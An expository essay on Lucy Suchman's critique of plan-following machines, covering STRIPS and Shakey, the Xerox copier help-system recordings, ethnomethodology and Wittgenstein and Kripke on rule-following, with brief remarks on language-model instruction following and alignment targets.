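# Situated action: Lucy Suchman's critique of plan-following machines and its bearing on AI alignment

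## Two accounts of purposeful action

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, used the term "situated action" for action that people work out in response to their actual circumstances, with plans as one resource among others. She contrasted it with the view, then common in artificial intelligence and psychology, that purposeful action means carrying out a plan the actor already has. Suchman had come to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 as a doctoral student. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded 2007 edition of the book, she recalls that colleagues there were designing a computerised help system for a photocopier that customers found "too complicated". Her recordings of people using the copier became the case study of her thesis, which was published as a book in 1987 and had more readers in computing than in anthropology.

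Designers had begun to speak of people "interacting" with computers, and Suchman asked what that would require. Interaction between people depends on each being able to make sense of what the other does, so she first took up the older question of how people manage this. This is hard to explain because the same behaviour can express any number of intentions, and people can act on an intention in any number of ways. The two rival accounts differ over what connects intentions to behaviour and where to look for that connection.

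The thesis opens by contrasting two navigators. A European navigator charts a course before he leaves, relates every move to it and spends the voyage trying to stay on it. When something unexpected happens, he first changes the plan and then responds. A navigator from Truk (now Chuuk), an island group in Micronesia, sets off with only an objective. He steers by the wind, the waves, the current, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to where he is going at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. The anthropologist Thomas Gladwin drew this contrast in a 1964 article, and Suchman used the wording of a 1966 summary by Gerald Berreman, her thesis adviser.

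Suchman sees the same kind of action in both the European and the Trukese navigator, rather than a contrast between planners and improvisers: "the essential nature of situated action, however planned or unplanned, is Trukese". The European also has to deal with the sea as he finds it. But he has a chart to produce when someone asks how he got there, so the chart comes to look like the explanation of the voyage. Gladwin himself distinguished the two more sharply. He thought that the European, once he had his plan, could carry it out with "a minimum of thought", though he allowed that the Trukese intention to reach a particular island might itself count as a plan. The sailors therefore illustrate Suchman's position, but the argument for it has to come from elsewhere.

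### The planning model

The classic statement of the view Suchman opposed is Miller, Galanter and Pribram's *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Behaviourist psychologists had explained conduct by links between stimulus and response, and the book added an organising process between the two. Its basic unit was a loop of test, operate, test and exit. For example, a cook tastes the soup, adds salt, tastes again and stops when it is right. A Plan is a hierarchy of instructions that controls the order in which an organism acts. Suchman quotes the book as holding that a Plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer", and that an intention is "the uncompleted parts of a Plan whose execution has already begun". In this strong form of the planning model, the plan is inside the actor and produces the action.

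The computer scientist Phil Agre, in his part of Hammond, Agre and colleagues (1990), *Execution-time Response*, found that the book conflated two theories. In one, an organism retrieves a complete plan and executes it, which explains the structure of its behaviour but leaves it hardly able to adapt. In the other, the organism assembles the plan piece by piece as it acts, so it can adapt, but the plan no longer explains the structure. Suchman objected that any behaviour can be broken down into steps, so a theory that finds a plan at every level of detail gives no way to distinguish a deliberate act from a reflex. She also objected that people do things on purpose without planning them, as when a driver brakes because a child runs into the road.

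Agre names STRIPS as the first system that worked by constructing plans and executing them. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed it at Stanford Research Institute, where it served to control Shakey, a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represent the world as a set of logical formulas. ATR(a) means that the robot is at place a, and AT(B, b) means that box B is at place b. An operator describes an action by what must hold beforehand and by what the action changes. Their example of an operator for pushing is this:

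| push(k, m, n) | The robot pushes object k from place m to place n |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | ATR(m) and AT(k, m): the robot and the object are both at m |
| Facts deleted | ATR(m); AT(k, m) |
| Facts added | ATR(n); AT(k, n) |

STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. If the proof fails, the program uses the unfinished part to identify what has to change. It then searches for an operator whose added facts would let the proof continue, and makes that operator's preconditions a new goal.

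Nilsson and Fikes (1970) work through an example in *STRIPS*, a technical note they wrote before the program was complete. The robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The task is to get B to k and C anywhere except c. The robot must be at c to push C, so it first has to go there from a. The program leaves C's destination open. The robot must then be at b to push B to k, and it will be if it pushes C to b. The finished plan is to go from a to c, push C from c to b, and push B from b to k.

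All of this happens before the robot moves. Fikes and Nilsson note that applying an operator changes only the formulas, while a separate routine makes the robot act. An earlier program by Cordell Green needed explicit statements of everything that an action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. STRIPS avoids most of it by treating whatever an operator does not delete as still true.

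That works as long as the formulas match the room. If somebody moves box B while the robot is on its way to c, they no longer match. Shakey's designers expected surprises during execution, so they added a monitoring program called PLANEX. By Suchman's account, PLANEX tracked the progress of the plan rather than the robot's actual moves. It added a margin of error to the robot's estimated position after each move and triggered the camera only when the accumulated error had grown large. Fikes later designed the copier help system at PARC.

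### Understanding as the recognition of plans

If action is the execution of a plan, then understanding someone means working out which plan they are executing. AI researchers called this plan recognition and based a theory of communication on it. In computer scientist James Allen's version, which Suchman quotes, one party has a goal, forms a plan that includes asking the other for information, and asks. The other infers the plan from the question and answers accordingly. On this account, an utterance is an operator like push, with preconditions and effects, except that its effects are on the hearer's beliefs and goals.

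The planning account had some experimental support. Schmidt and colleagues reported in 1978 that people who had to make sense of another person's actions settled on a single hypothesis about the plan. They explained away actions that did not fit before they would give the hypothesis up, and sometimes they waited to see what came next. The researchers concluded that understanding action is plan recognition. But the experiment shows only that people are good at attributing plans, not that the attributed plan existed beforehand and produced the action. To call this "recognition" is to assume that it did.

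Suchman takes an example from the linguist John Gumperz in which one secretary asks another, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?" The other tells her to go ahead and take her break, though the question did not mention one. Suchman agrees that the second secretary recognised the first one's plan, and asks how. A rule about secretaries who ask about a colleague's movements around break time would fit this office and few others. The general rule that questions can serve as requests covers far more cases, but it does not explain how the second secretary knew that the first wanted a break.

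A defender of the planning model can reply that the hearer drew on background knowledge about offices, and that a machine could have the same knowledge if someone wrote it down. Researchers were trying to write such knowledge down, as "scripts" for restaurants, birthday parties and classrooms. Suchman grants that they had made substantial progress in specialised areas, but she doubts that the approach can work for common sense, because she thinks the list of things to write down has no natural end. She supports this with an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students. He asked them to write a simple conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The more precision he demanded, the longer the right-hand side grew. When he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they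 gave up. Each clarification had brought in further matters that needed clarifying. Suchman concludes that the students were producing new descriptions, which the speakers had never needed in order to understand each other, rather than copying out a store of shared knowledge.

### Order that people produce as they go

Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make their actions intelligible to one another. Sociologists had usually explained orderly conduct by people's compliance with shared norms. Garfinkel argued instead that people produce the order afresh on each occasion, through practices they take for granted, and that the sociologist's task is to describe those practices. In one of them, which he called the documentary method of interpretation, people treat what somebody does as evidence of an underlying purpose, then use that purpose to interpret what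 the person does next.

He tested how far this goes with a contrived counselling session. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students found advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more and changed their mind, or that the reply had some deeper point. Suchman compares this with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which produced its replies using simple rules attached to keywords. Some users mistook it for a colleague at another terminal. In both cases one party did all the interpreting, so a user's sense of being understood is poor evidence that anything at the other end understood them.

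Interpretation of this kind depends heavily on the occasion. Indexicality is the dependence of an expression's meaning on the occasion of its use. In the secretary's question, "here" means that office, and the ten minutes start at about the moment she asks. Philosophers and linguists mostly reserved the term for words like these, but ethnomethodologists extended it to all language in use. The same question shows why. A hearer who knows which place and time the secretary means still has to recognize that she wants a break, and for that the hearer needs to know the time of day and the habits of the office.

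Conversation analysis, a neighbouring field, closely studies recorded talk to find how speakers produce order and understanding. A turn is one party's contribution before the other responds, and many turns come in pairs, such as a question and its answer. Because a question makes an answer due, people hear whatever follows it as a response. They hear "I gotta work" as a no when it follows "Are you coming?", and they hear silence as a response too. In a consultation that Suchman cites from Richard Frankel's research, a patient asks for reassurance that chemotherapy will not have lasting effects on having children. The doctor says nothing for 2.2 seconds. The patient takes the pause as bad news and asks, "It will?", and the doctor replies, "I'm afraid so."

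A question can go unanswered for several turns and still call for an answer. A customer named Boyd telephones to order vermilion paint, and the seller asks how many tubes. Boyd asks what a tube costs now, learns that it is £3.19, and asks whether that is for the large tube. Boyd's questions open a side sequence, which suspends the seller's question without cancelling it. Boyd finally decides to work out the quantity and ring back, and explains the missing answer by apologising for not having been sure of the price.

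Side sequences often serve repair, the work of noticing and correcting a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. For example, a doctor asks a patient about palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that her feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor explains that the word refers to the heart beating very fast, and the patient says no again, this time to the question the doctor meant. If she had stopped after her first "no", the doctor would have had a plausible answer and no sign that she had misunderstood. Analysts use the term "garden path" for cases where a mistake passes as correct and the misunderstanding surfaces only later, when its source may be hard to find.

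On the planning model, communication succeeds because hearers reliably identify speakers' intentions. Suchman argues from this material that hearers are often unsure or wrong, and that talk goes well anyway because each reply shows the previous speaker how the hearer understood them, usually soon enough to correct a misunderstanding. The transcripts are good evidence that people constantly detect and correct misunderstandings this way. But they don't show that plans play no part in action, since Boyd called in order to buy paint.

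### What Suchman claims about plans

Suchman's thesis concerns what plans do, not whether they exist. A plan, in her sense, is a description of a course of action that people make beforehand or cite afterwards. A plan made beforehand guides the action but is inherently vague, because nobody can foresee all the circumstances. This vagueness is useful because it lets people state an intention without first describing every move. When people cite a plan afterwards to explain what happened, they leave out the improvising. Suchman writes that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it".

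Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can omit most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, but it helps only a traveller who can relate the map to the terrain. A plan did control what the robot Shakey did next. Suchman argues that plans do not control human action in this way, and that designers who assume otherwise when building a machine have confused the plan with the action.

Suchman does not deny that people have plans, although some of her sentences come close to it. Following the philosopher George Herbert Mead, she writes that rationality anticipates action and reconstructs it afterwards "rather than" directing it, which would give plans little role while the action is under way. The comparison with a map gives them a larger role, because travellers look at maps on the road. Agre, in Hammond and colleagues, states the moderate reading, which is that people make and use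 plans all the time, and that these plans are resources for an activity but neither fully specify nor cause it. Suchman later writes in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that prescriptive representations "presuppose contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify".

The two sides can therefore agree that a plan is incomplete when the action starts, but they disagree about how to complete it. In the planning model, the remedy is more detail, more background knowledge and closer monitoring. Suchman replies that added detail also needs interpreting, and that only somebody with access to the circumstances can interpret it.

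### Instructions to a language model

A STRIPS plan was a list of steps that a programmer could print and read. Most of today's AI assistants are instead built on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With only that training, the network continues whatever text it is given, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, using examples of good responses and judgements about which of two responses is better. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools in a series of actions, such as searching files or running programs, often with no human reply between them.

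Developers also have to choose such a system's alignment target, which is what its behaviour should match: the user's instructions, the intentions behind them, the user's interests, or some set of values. These can differ even in ordinary requests. A user who tells an agent to delete all the old drafts may have forgotten that one of them is the only copy of a chapter. The instruction covers that file, though the user almost certainly did not mean to delete it. The meaning of "all" and "old" depends on the situation, as the meaning of "here" did in the secretary's question, but she got a reply before she left her desk, whereas the agent may delete the files without asking.

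## The copier help system at Xerox

The designers of the copier's help system wanted it to work like an experienced colleague who asks what the job is and then gives each instruction when the user is ready for it. Xerox had a commercial reason to want this. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, explains that the company stayed ahead of its competitors by making more versatile copiers, but these were harder to use. A copier with 100 functions has little advantage over a rival with 50 if customers can manage only three or four on either. Longer instructions risked overwhelming users, and Duguid repeats a story that somebody proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first.

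Richard Fikes, one of the two developers of STRIPS, built an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge of a narrow subject as rules and applies them to a particular case. In *Xerox Operability Project*, Henderson (2025) calls Fikes's "expert coach" Bluebonnet and dates it to 1981 and 1982. Austin Henderson and Suchman staffed the wider project, which began when a manager from Xerox's service division asked PARC about putting a display on a copier.

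### From the user's answers to the next instruction

The user started by filling in a form on a video display, indicating whether the original was bound, whether it was on standard paper, roughly how many images there were to copy, how many copies to make, and whether to staple them, reduce them or print on both sides. When the user selected "Proceed", the program stored the answers as a job specification. The specification determined the plan, which the program presented as a series of instructions. The designers assumed that a user following the instructions was carrying out the plan, so the program could interpret whatever the user did next as progress through it.

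Making two-sided copies of a bound document took the longest. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, which it fed through a part called the Recirculating Document Handler. A user with a bound journal first had to copy it page by page to make a loose master copy, then load the master into the handler. To copy a bound page, the user pulled a latch marked "Bound Document Aid" and raised the handler, which exposed a glass plate. The document cover, a smaller part, slid across the glass over the original.

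Suchman reproduces the procedure for copying a bound page, which had six steps:

| Step | What the program does | What must already hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the control panel | |
| 2 | Shows the instruction to raise the document handler | |
| 3 | Shows the instructions to place the original on the glass and slide the document cover over it | |
| 4 | Makes the copier ready | |
| 5 | Shows the instruction to press Start | The panel is set, the handler is up, the cover is closed and the copier is ready |
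| 6 | Completes the printing | The copier is printing |

Whenever the copier's state changed, the program began at step 6 and worked backwards. If the copier was not printing, the program went to step 5 and checked its four conditions. Each condition pointed to the step that would satisfy it. For example, if the handler was up and the document cover was still open, the check led to step 3, and the user saw the instructions for placing the original and closing the cover. Once the user closed the cover, the same check led to Start.

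The program could usually choose the right instruction by checking the copier's state, without any record of what the user had done, because most of the actions that mattered changed that state. If a user undid a step, the program found the condition unmet at its next check and showed the instruction again. If a condition was already met from an earlier job, the program skipped the instruction for it.

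One pair of users had copied a page when they found that their original was larger than standard paper. They went back to the form, asked for a reduction and selected "Proceed". One of them remembered that a Start box had appeared the last time, and it appeared again. The first time, the program had also taken them through raising the handler and closing the cover. This time it left those instructions out because the cover was still closed. The users did not notice the difference, and Suchman counts that as a success of the design.

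The method relied on inferring a lot from a few sensors. The copier could not detect whether there was a document on the glass, so the program treated a closed cover as a sign that there was. Most displays also contained several instructions, and only the last had to produce an effect that the sensors could detect. A user who laid the page face up and then closed the cover would still get the Start instruction, which would seem to confirm that every step, including placing the page, had been done correctly.

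### Recording people at the copier

The customers' complaint puzzled the copier's designers, since even a complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman and her colleagues went to investigate, and she spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users of the same copier, which then had written instructions but no help system. The users were visibly confused. Suchman was equally confused when she tried to work out what their trouble was, and she concluded that she would need video. According to Henderson, these visits took place in January and February 1981 at Stanford University and the nearby Stanford Research Institute, and the machine was a Xerox 8200.

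For her thesis, Suchman recorded people using the copier with the help system for the first time. The designers intended the system to explain itself to people with no introduction to the machine, so beginners were a fair test of it. She also expected the beginners' difficulties to reveal work that experienced users do unnoticed. She gave the beginners tasks that new users had found difficult in the offices, then left them alone.

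Suchman encouraged people to come in pairs. Two people using a copier together have to tell each other what they think is happening, what they have done and what remains, and the recording captures this without an interviewer asking. She did not use a controlled experiment or a ready-made scheme for classifying actions, because either would have assumed in advance the description of situated action she was looking for.

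She set out her transcripts in four columns. The following is a condensed version of one of them, in which a pair prepares to copy a page from a journal:

| User's actions the machine cannot detect | User's actions it can detect | Effects the user can see | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | The display shows how to raise the handler | The user has a bound document |
| One user reads the instruction aloud while the other struggles with the latch, and they consult the picture | They raise the handler | The display shows how to place the original and close the cover | The glass is now accessible |
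| They work out what a "registration guide" is, place the journal and find the document cover | They close the document cover | The display shows the Start instruction | The copier is ready to print |

The two middle columns hold everything that passed between the people and the machine. One outer column holds the users' understanding of what was going on, and the other holds the designer's. The exchange went smoothly when the outer columns agreed, and Suchman could find the line where they diverged when they did not.

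Nearly everything that helped Suchman understand the users' behaviour was in the left-hand column, and most of it was talk. The user who read the instructions aloud also watched the other user's hands. When the latch stuck, this user repeated the line about lifting, and during a pause asked, "Want me to read it again?" Suchman observes that this user was doing the help system's job of fitting the instructions to the other user's progress.

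### Instructions that came back

Users applied the conventions of conversation to the displays. They took a new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last thing correctly, and a long silence as a sign that they had not finished. These interpretations often helped. One pair, told to remove the copies from the output tray, took papers out of the document handler instead. When nothing happened for 15 seconds, they looked at the instruction again, found the right tray in the picture and corrected themselves, although the copier had not detected their error.

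A repeated instruction was harder for users to interpret. It could mean that they should do the same thing again, as when copying page after page, or that they had done it wrong.

The pair who had asked for a reduction ran into this later in the same job. After finishing their loose master copy, they made two-sided copies from it, but the pages came out in the wrong order, so they tried again. The form still described their document as bound, which was true in a sense because they were still trying to copy a bound journal. The program therefore returned to the instruction for raising the handler. The pair expected it to move on "after it realizes that we've done all that". After eight seconds, one of them suggested changing the job description. They opened the form, changed nothing and selected "Proceed", and the same instruction came back.

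They then tried to deceive the machine. One proposed lifting the handler and putting it down again, saying, "Maybe it'll think we're done." The display moved forward when the handler went up, and back when it came down. Suchman notes that the trick would have worked if they had closed the smaller document cover instead. Finally, one realised the form was the problem and proposed answering no to the question about binding. "Not anymore," said the other. Once they answered no, the program selected the plan for loose sheets.

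The users remembered making the loose master copy in front of them, but the program had only an answer on a form and the positions of a few moving parts. These were consistent with each other, so the program detected no problem. The users fixed the problem when they worked out that they had to describe the document as it now was, even though their overall purpose had not changed.

At least three pairs ran into another problem. The display instructed them to slide the document cover left over the original until it latched. They had just raised a large hinged unit and had not noticed the smaller cover inside it, so they mistook the whole unit for the document cover and pushed it down. That returned the copier to its starting position. The program detected that the unit was down and showed the instruction for raising it, which they had followed a minute earlier. Suchman points out that closing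 the unit was the only wrong action the program would have responded to at that point.

One pair saw something new on the display and concluded that they must have closed the cover correctly. One of them was uneasy: "I didn't slide anything firmly to the left. I just banged it down." When users did recognise the instruction, they looked for a reason it had returned. One decided that the copier was now "supposed to do it by itself", and waited. Later the same user read the note that the handler must be raised to place the document, and inferred that the document was misplaced on the glass. The copier had no sensor that could have detected this. Another pair went back to the form and selected "Help", which explained the form but not the loop.

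Suchman argues that users were slow to recognise the loop because nothing quite like it happens in conversation. A person whose instruction has been misunderstood usually rephrases it or points instead of repeating it word for word. The program could not detect that the users were pushing down the wrong part, so it repeated the display. The pairs who escaped did so by going over the instruction again with the copier in front of them. One user focused on the word "slide", which did not fit a part that swings down on a hinge, and then found the cover that did slide.

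### A false alarm and a garden path

In a false alarm, a user believes something has gone wrong when the machine is working as designed. One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. After they copied the first page, the display showed instructions to slide the cover back and remove the original. One of them looked at the output and said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." They studied the display in silence, then asked what to do.

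The single sheet was the first page of the master copy, which the procedure should have produced at that stage. An overview on an earlier display had explained that the users needed a master, but they had evidently not understood what this implied. They saw one sheet where they expected five, and the display showed no sign of a problem. The sensors had registered a correctly copied page, so the program offered the next step. It did not correct the users' mistaken expectation because they had expressed it only to each other.

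The misunderstanding persisted, and later the pair waited for the other four copies to come out by themselves. After 11 seconds they decided they might have to go through the whole procedure five times. They had not yet followed one instruction on the display, to lower the handler until it latched, which would have let them go on to make the five copies. Suchman suggests that this step looked to them like tidying up, as a cook puts the bowls away once the cake is baked.

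In the garden path, by contrast, the users made a mistake without suspecting it. Two users wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. The display showed an instruction to place all their originals in the document handler. They gave no sign of reading it, probably because they had used copiers that took one page at a time and thought they already knew what to do. They put in the first page and pressed Start, and the machine made four copies of it.

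The display read, "The copies have been made." One of the users looked at it and asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anybody who knew the copier would have realized from the question that there were more pages and that the users had misunderstood how to load them. The message was true of the one page in the handler, but it fitted the user's interpretation equally well.

The user took out the first page and put in the second, but the program was still finishing the previous job. Its sensors registered that the handler was full again, so the display returned to the instruction to remove the originals. The user said, "I've moved the original. And put in the second copy." The program could not finish until the handler was empty, while the user thought the second page was ready and was waiting for it to be copied.

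The user took "all of your originals" to mean the page to be copied next, but the program treated whatever was in the handler as the full set. The designers had to write the instruction for any user with any document, so they relied on each user to apply "all" to the right pages. This let the machine accept a document of any length, but it could not detect that two pages were missing. By the time the display contradicted what the user was doing, the mistake was several steps back and nothing on the screen indicated it.

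### Anticipating the user and responding to the user

Suchman used the recordings to examine two principles for designing an interactive machine. Under the first, a relevant response anticipates what the other party will do, so the designer should predict the user's actions and prepare a reply to each. This approach is limited by how well the designer can foresee what people will do. Under the second, a relevant response is prompted by what the other party has actually done, so the machine should depend as little as possible on a fixed sequence. Such a machine has to detect what has happened, draw the right inference and construct a suitable reply.

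The help system seemed responsive because its designer had predicted what users would need. One user read that the job required the Bound Document Aid and began to ask where it was. Before the user finished the question, the display changed to a picture of the aid, which must have looked like an answer. The designer had correctly predicted the question, but the timing was accidental. The display changed when the copier finished setting its control panel, regardless of what the user was saying.

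At other times, the instructions didn't answer the question users had. Users who wanted to know which part was the document cover found a note on what it was for, and others who couldn't see how to put paper in a tray found a description of where the tray was. The designer had dealt with this by supplying a diagram and an explanation with each instruction, and Suchman grants that this often worked. Users also filled gaps in the instructions by trying things. One pair pushed a latch, saw the unit begin to open and decided that this must be what the instruction meant.

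She concludes that the basic difficulty was an asymmetry of access, a difference between what the user and the machine could perceive of the situation. The users could interpret the machine by looking, listening, remembering, talking and inferring. The program received input only from the form and a handful of switches, which she compares to seeing the user's behaviour through a keyhole. Misunderstandings that two people would have quickly cleared up became "fatal" because no evidence of them reached the program. In a 1999 interview quoted in Malone's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman added that assuming a plan could not make up for such limited access to what people were actually doing.

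The users in the loop also did not know which of their actions the copier could detect, though Suchman gives this side of the asymmetry less emphasis. A user who knew that the copier registered only the position of the large unit and the small cover could easily have worked out why the instruction returned. Suchman says that part of becoming proficient with the machine is learning that it responds only to actions, never to assertions.

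### How much the recordings establish

The recordings cannot show how often the system failed, because Suchman chose tasks that were likely to go wrong and people who had never used it. Some of the trouble would have disappeared with a day's practice. She studied one copier with one program and did not record people doing the same jobs with a human coach or a program built on a different model, so the study cannot separate the effects of the planning model from those of poor labels and confusing parts. For example, "document cover" was a bad name for a part hidden inside a larger cover, and it might have misled a user with printed instructions just as badly.

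The transcripts show how each problem came about, and often which action started it. Readers can check Suchman's interpretations against the users' own words, and the loop recurs with different people. This is good evidence that the program's few measurements fit several different situations, and that it had no way to tell them apart.

In a footnote on the garden path, Suchman considers whether better sensors would have been enough. She concedes that "one could easily imagine a test" for whether the handler held more than one page. But she says a test is a substitute for what an observer learns from the users' talk, and some versions of the problem will be easier to test for than others.

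Her concession supports a broader conclusion than she draws. A page count alone would not have been enough, since people do copy single sheets, but users had already entered the approximate number of images on the form. The program could have compared the two numbers and prompted the user about any difference. Fixing the loop would have required no new sensor. The program only needed to record that the handler had gone up and come down again without the document cover closing, and show a message pointing to the right part.

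The other two episodes are harder to fix. A record that the users had already made a master copy would have helped the pair whose document was no longer bound. But their pages had come out in the wrong order, so they might equally have wanted to make a new master, and only they knew which they wanted. In the false alarm, a sensor would have had nothing to detect, because the paper, the copier and the users' actions were all as they should have been. The display could have explained that this sheet was the master and that the five copies would follow. That might have been enough if the designer had foreseen the confusion and the users had read the explanation.

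Research on human instructors also suggests that sensors were only part of the problem. Suchman describes a 1982 dissertation in which Julie Burke compared ways of teaching an apprentice to assemble a toy water pump. Whether the instructor spoke or wrote mattered less than whether the instructor and apprentice could respond to each other. Instructors on the telephone could not see the pump, but they adjusted their descriptions to the apprentice's replies. Instructors who had to record everything in advance tended to describe too much, because they would not be there to correct any trouble. The copier's users could change their answers on the form or ask for help with the current display, but they could not ask which part an instruction referred to or tell the program that they already had a loose copy.

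Duguid describes the underlying issue as the difference between practical and principled problems. More computing power can solve a practical problem, because the theory behind the attempt is sound, but not a principled one, because the designers have misunderstood the task. He warns that steady improvement in hardware makes it easy to mistake one for the other, and he regards Suchman's work as a successful attack on grounds of principle.

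Suchman's critique holds for the help system, since a faster processor running the same six steps would have sent users round the same loop. The recordings could not have shown that every machine must fail in this way. They do show that when a machine lacks access to what the user is doing, its designer cannot make up for that by assuming the user is following the plan. We would need recordings of current systems to learn whether people can correct those systems' misunderstandings by talking to them.

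### The video of the computer scientists

The best-known recording from the project shows two men trying to make double-sided copies. MIT Technology Review says they huddled over the instructions while single-sided copies piled up, and gave up after an hour. When senior Xerox managers first saw the recording, one said, "You must have got these guys off the loading dock." The men were Ron Kaplan, a well-known computational linguist, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Duguid also names Newell and describes the other man as a senior computational linguist at PARC.

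The film showed that people with technical training had trouble too. It is weaker evidence about the help system, because it probably shows the copier without it. Henderson says the 8200 was filmed from March to May 1981, when people came by appointment with their own copying jobs, and lists Fikes's coach as a later branch of the project. Malone gives the year as 1983, but Henderson's date is probably more reliable because Henderson was there.

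The copiers in the study already had the large green start button, and Xerox was advertising them as easy to use, according to a UX Magazine article that credits several PARC researchers. The article corrects a popular story that the film led Xerox engineers to invent the button. On the help system, however, Start was a box on the screen, and one user searched the machine for a button before a companion pointed to the display. In *Anthropology as Brand*, Suchman calls the story of the button's invention the opposite of her contribution, which was to question the green button.

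## The pupil, the clinic coders and the limits of instructions

Xerox could have reworded the instructions that misled the copier's users. A display that read "slide the small inner cover" would probably have kept several pairs from getting stuck in the loop. But the users would still have had to look at the machine and decide which part those words referred to. Some philosophers and sociologists argue that this holds for every instruction, because no instruction specifies how to apply it.

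### The pupil who adds 2

The best-known version of the argument is an arithmetic lesson imagined by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learned to write out series of numbers on command. Given the order "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he passes the teacher's tests up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't see the problem and replies, "But I went on in the same way."

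Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to a person who, when somebody points, looks from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Going over the old examples will not help, because everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both rules.

Giving the pupil a rule for applying the rule doesn't guarantee that he will continue the series correctly, because he can understand that rule oddly too. Suppose the teacher explains that he should always write the next number but one. The pupil agrees, but takes "next but one" in a way that leads from 1000 to 1004. The teacher then explains that it means leaving out exactly one number, and the pupil can understand this oddly as well. Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".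 Every explanation can be followed in more than one way, so it needs explaining as much as the original order did.

The teacher may object that the order meant writing 1002 after 1000 all along. Wittgenstein accepts this in one sense, since the teacher would have answered 1002 if asked what comes after 1000. But the teacher probably did not think of that step when giving the order, and certainly did not also think of 1868 after 1866 and 100036 after 100034. The series has infinitely many steps, so meaning the order cannot have consisted of thinking through them all in advance.

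This leads to the paradox that if any action can be interpreted as following a rule, no rule determines what to do. The same action can also be interpreted as breaking the rule, so "accord" and "conflict" no longer mean anything. Wittgenstein thinks this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding. He infers that there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is *not* an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

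### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the argument a sharper form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. He asks what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", and compares addition with an invented function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose somebody who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that the person has always meant quus by "plus", so the answer ought to be 5. Kripke calls this "absolutely wild", but asks which fact rules it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own past behaviour and mind.

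The person's past answers cannot settle the matter, since they fit both functions. A rule learned at school cannot settle it either. If the person says that adding means putting two heaps together and counting the result, the sceptic can interpret "counting" just as strangely, and the pupil's regress begins again.

Many philosophers have looked instead to dispositions, holding that a person means addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke's sceptic objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anybody to take in, and a function might differ from addition only for those. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Somebody who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, so on this view 28 is correct for whatever that person means by "plus". Dispositions also concern what a person would answer, whereas meaning addition concerns what they should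 answer.

Simon Blackburn replied to the objection about large numbers that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in a similar way. A glass is disposed to break if somebody strikes it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would have the same physical nature there, while a person adding the largest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. David Lewis argued, closer to most people's first reaction, that addition is the more natural thing to mean because it involves doing the same thing throughout, whereas quus brings in an arbitrary change. His critics doubt that one idea of naturalness can cover both mathematical functions and the properties that appear in laws of nature. They also say that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from which hypothesis is simplest.

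The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person settles what they meant. Kripke then considers how people could still talk about meaning. They could say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough. This would still be useful, for example in telling which grocers can be relied on to count out five apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make clear that Kripke endorsed neither the sceptic's argument nor this response to it. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

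### What the clinic coders already knew

The problem also arises in ordinary work. In the first chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), Harold Garfinkel describes a study of how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles selected applicants for treatment. Graduate students read the clinic's case folders and filled in a coding sheet, using written instructions for classifying what they found. Researchers usually check work like this by having two people code the same folders and measuring how often they agree. Garfinkel also wanted to know how the coders arrived at their answers.

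He found that the coders relied on knowing how the clinic worked. Staff had written the records in the folders as part of their work, for readers who knew the clinic's routines. To decide what a note meant, the coders needed some idea of what the staff normally did with applicants, which was what the coding was supposed to find out.

Garfinkel named the practices the coders used to make the instructions fit the folders. "Et cetera" meant, roughly, treating a case the instructions did not mention as belonging with those they did. "Unless" allowed for unwritten exceptions. Coders would also "let it pass" when something did not quite fit. The last, "factum valet", is an old legal phrase for treating a prohibited action as correct once somebody has done it.

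Garfinkel thought the coders needed these practices to recognise what the instructions referred to, and would need them for more detailed instructions as well. A research supervisor might regard the practices as carelessness and write tighter instructions. Garfinkel compared this complaint to saying that one could see what was keeping a roof up if only the walls were out of the way.

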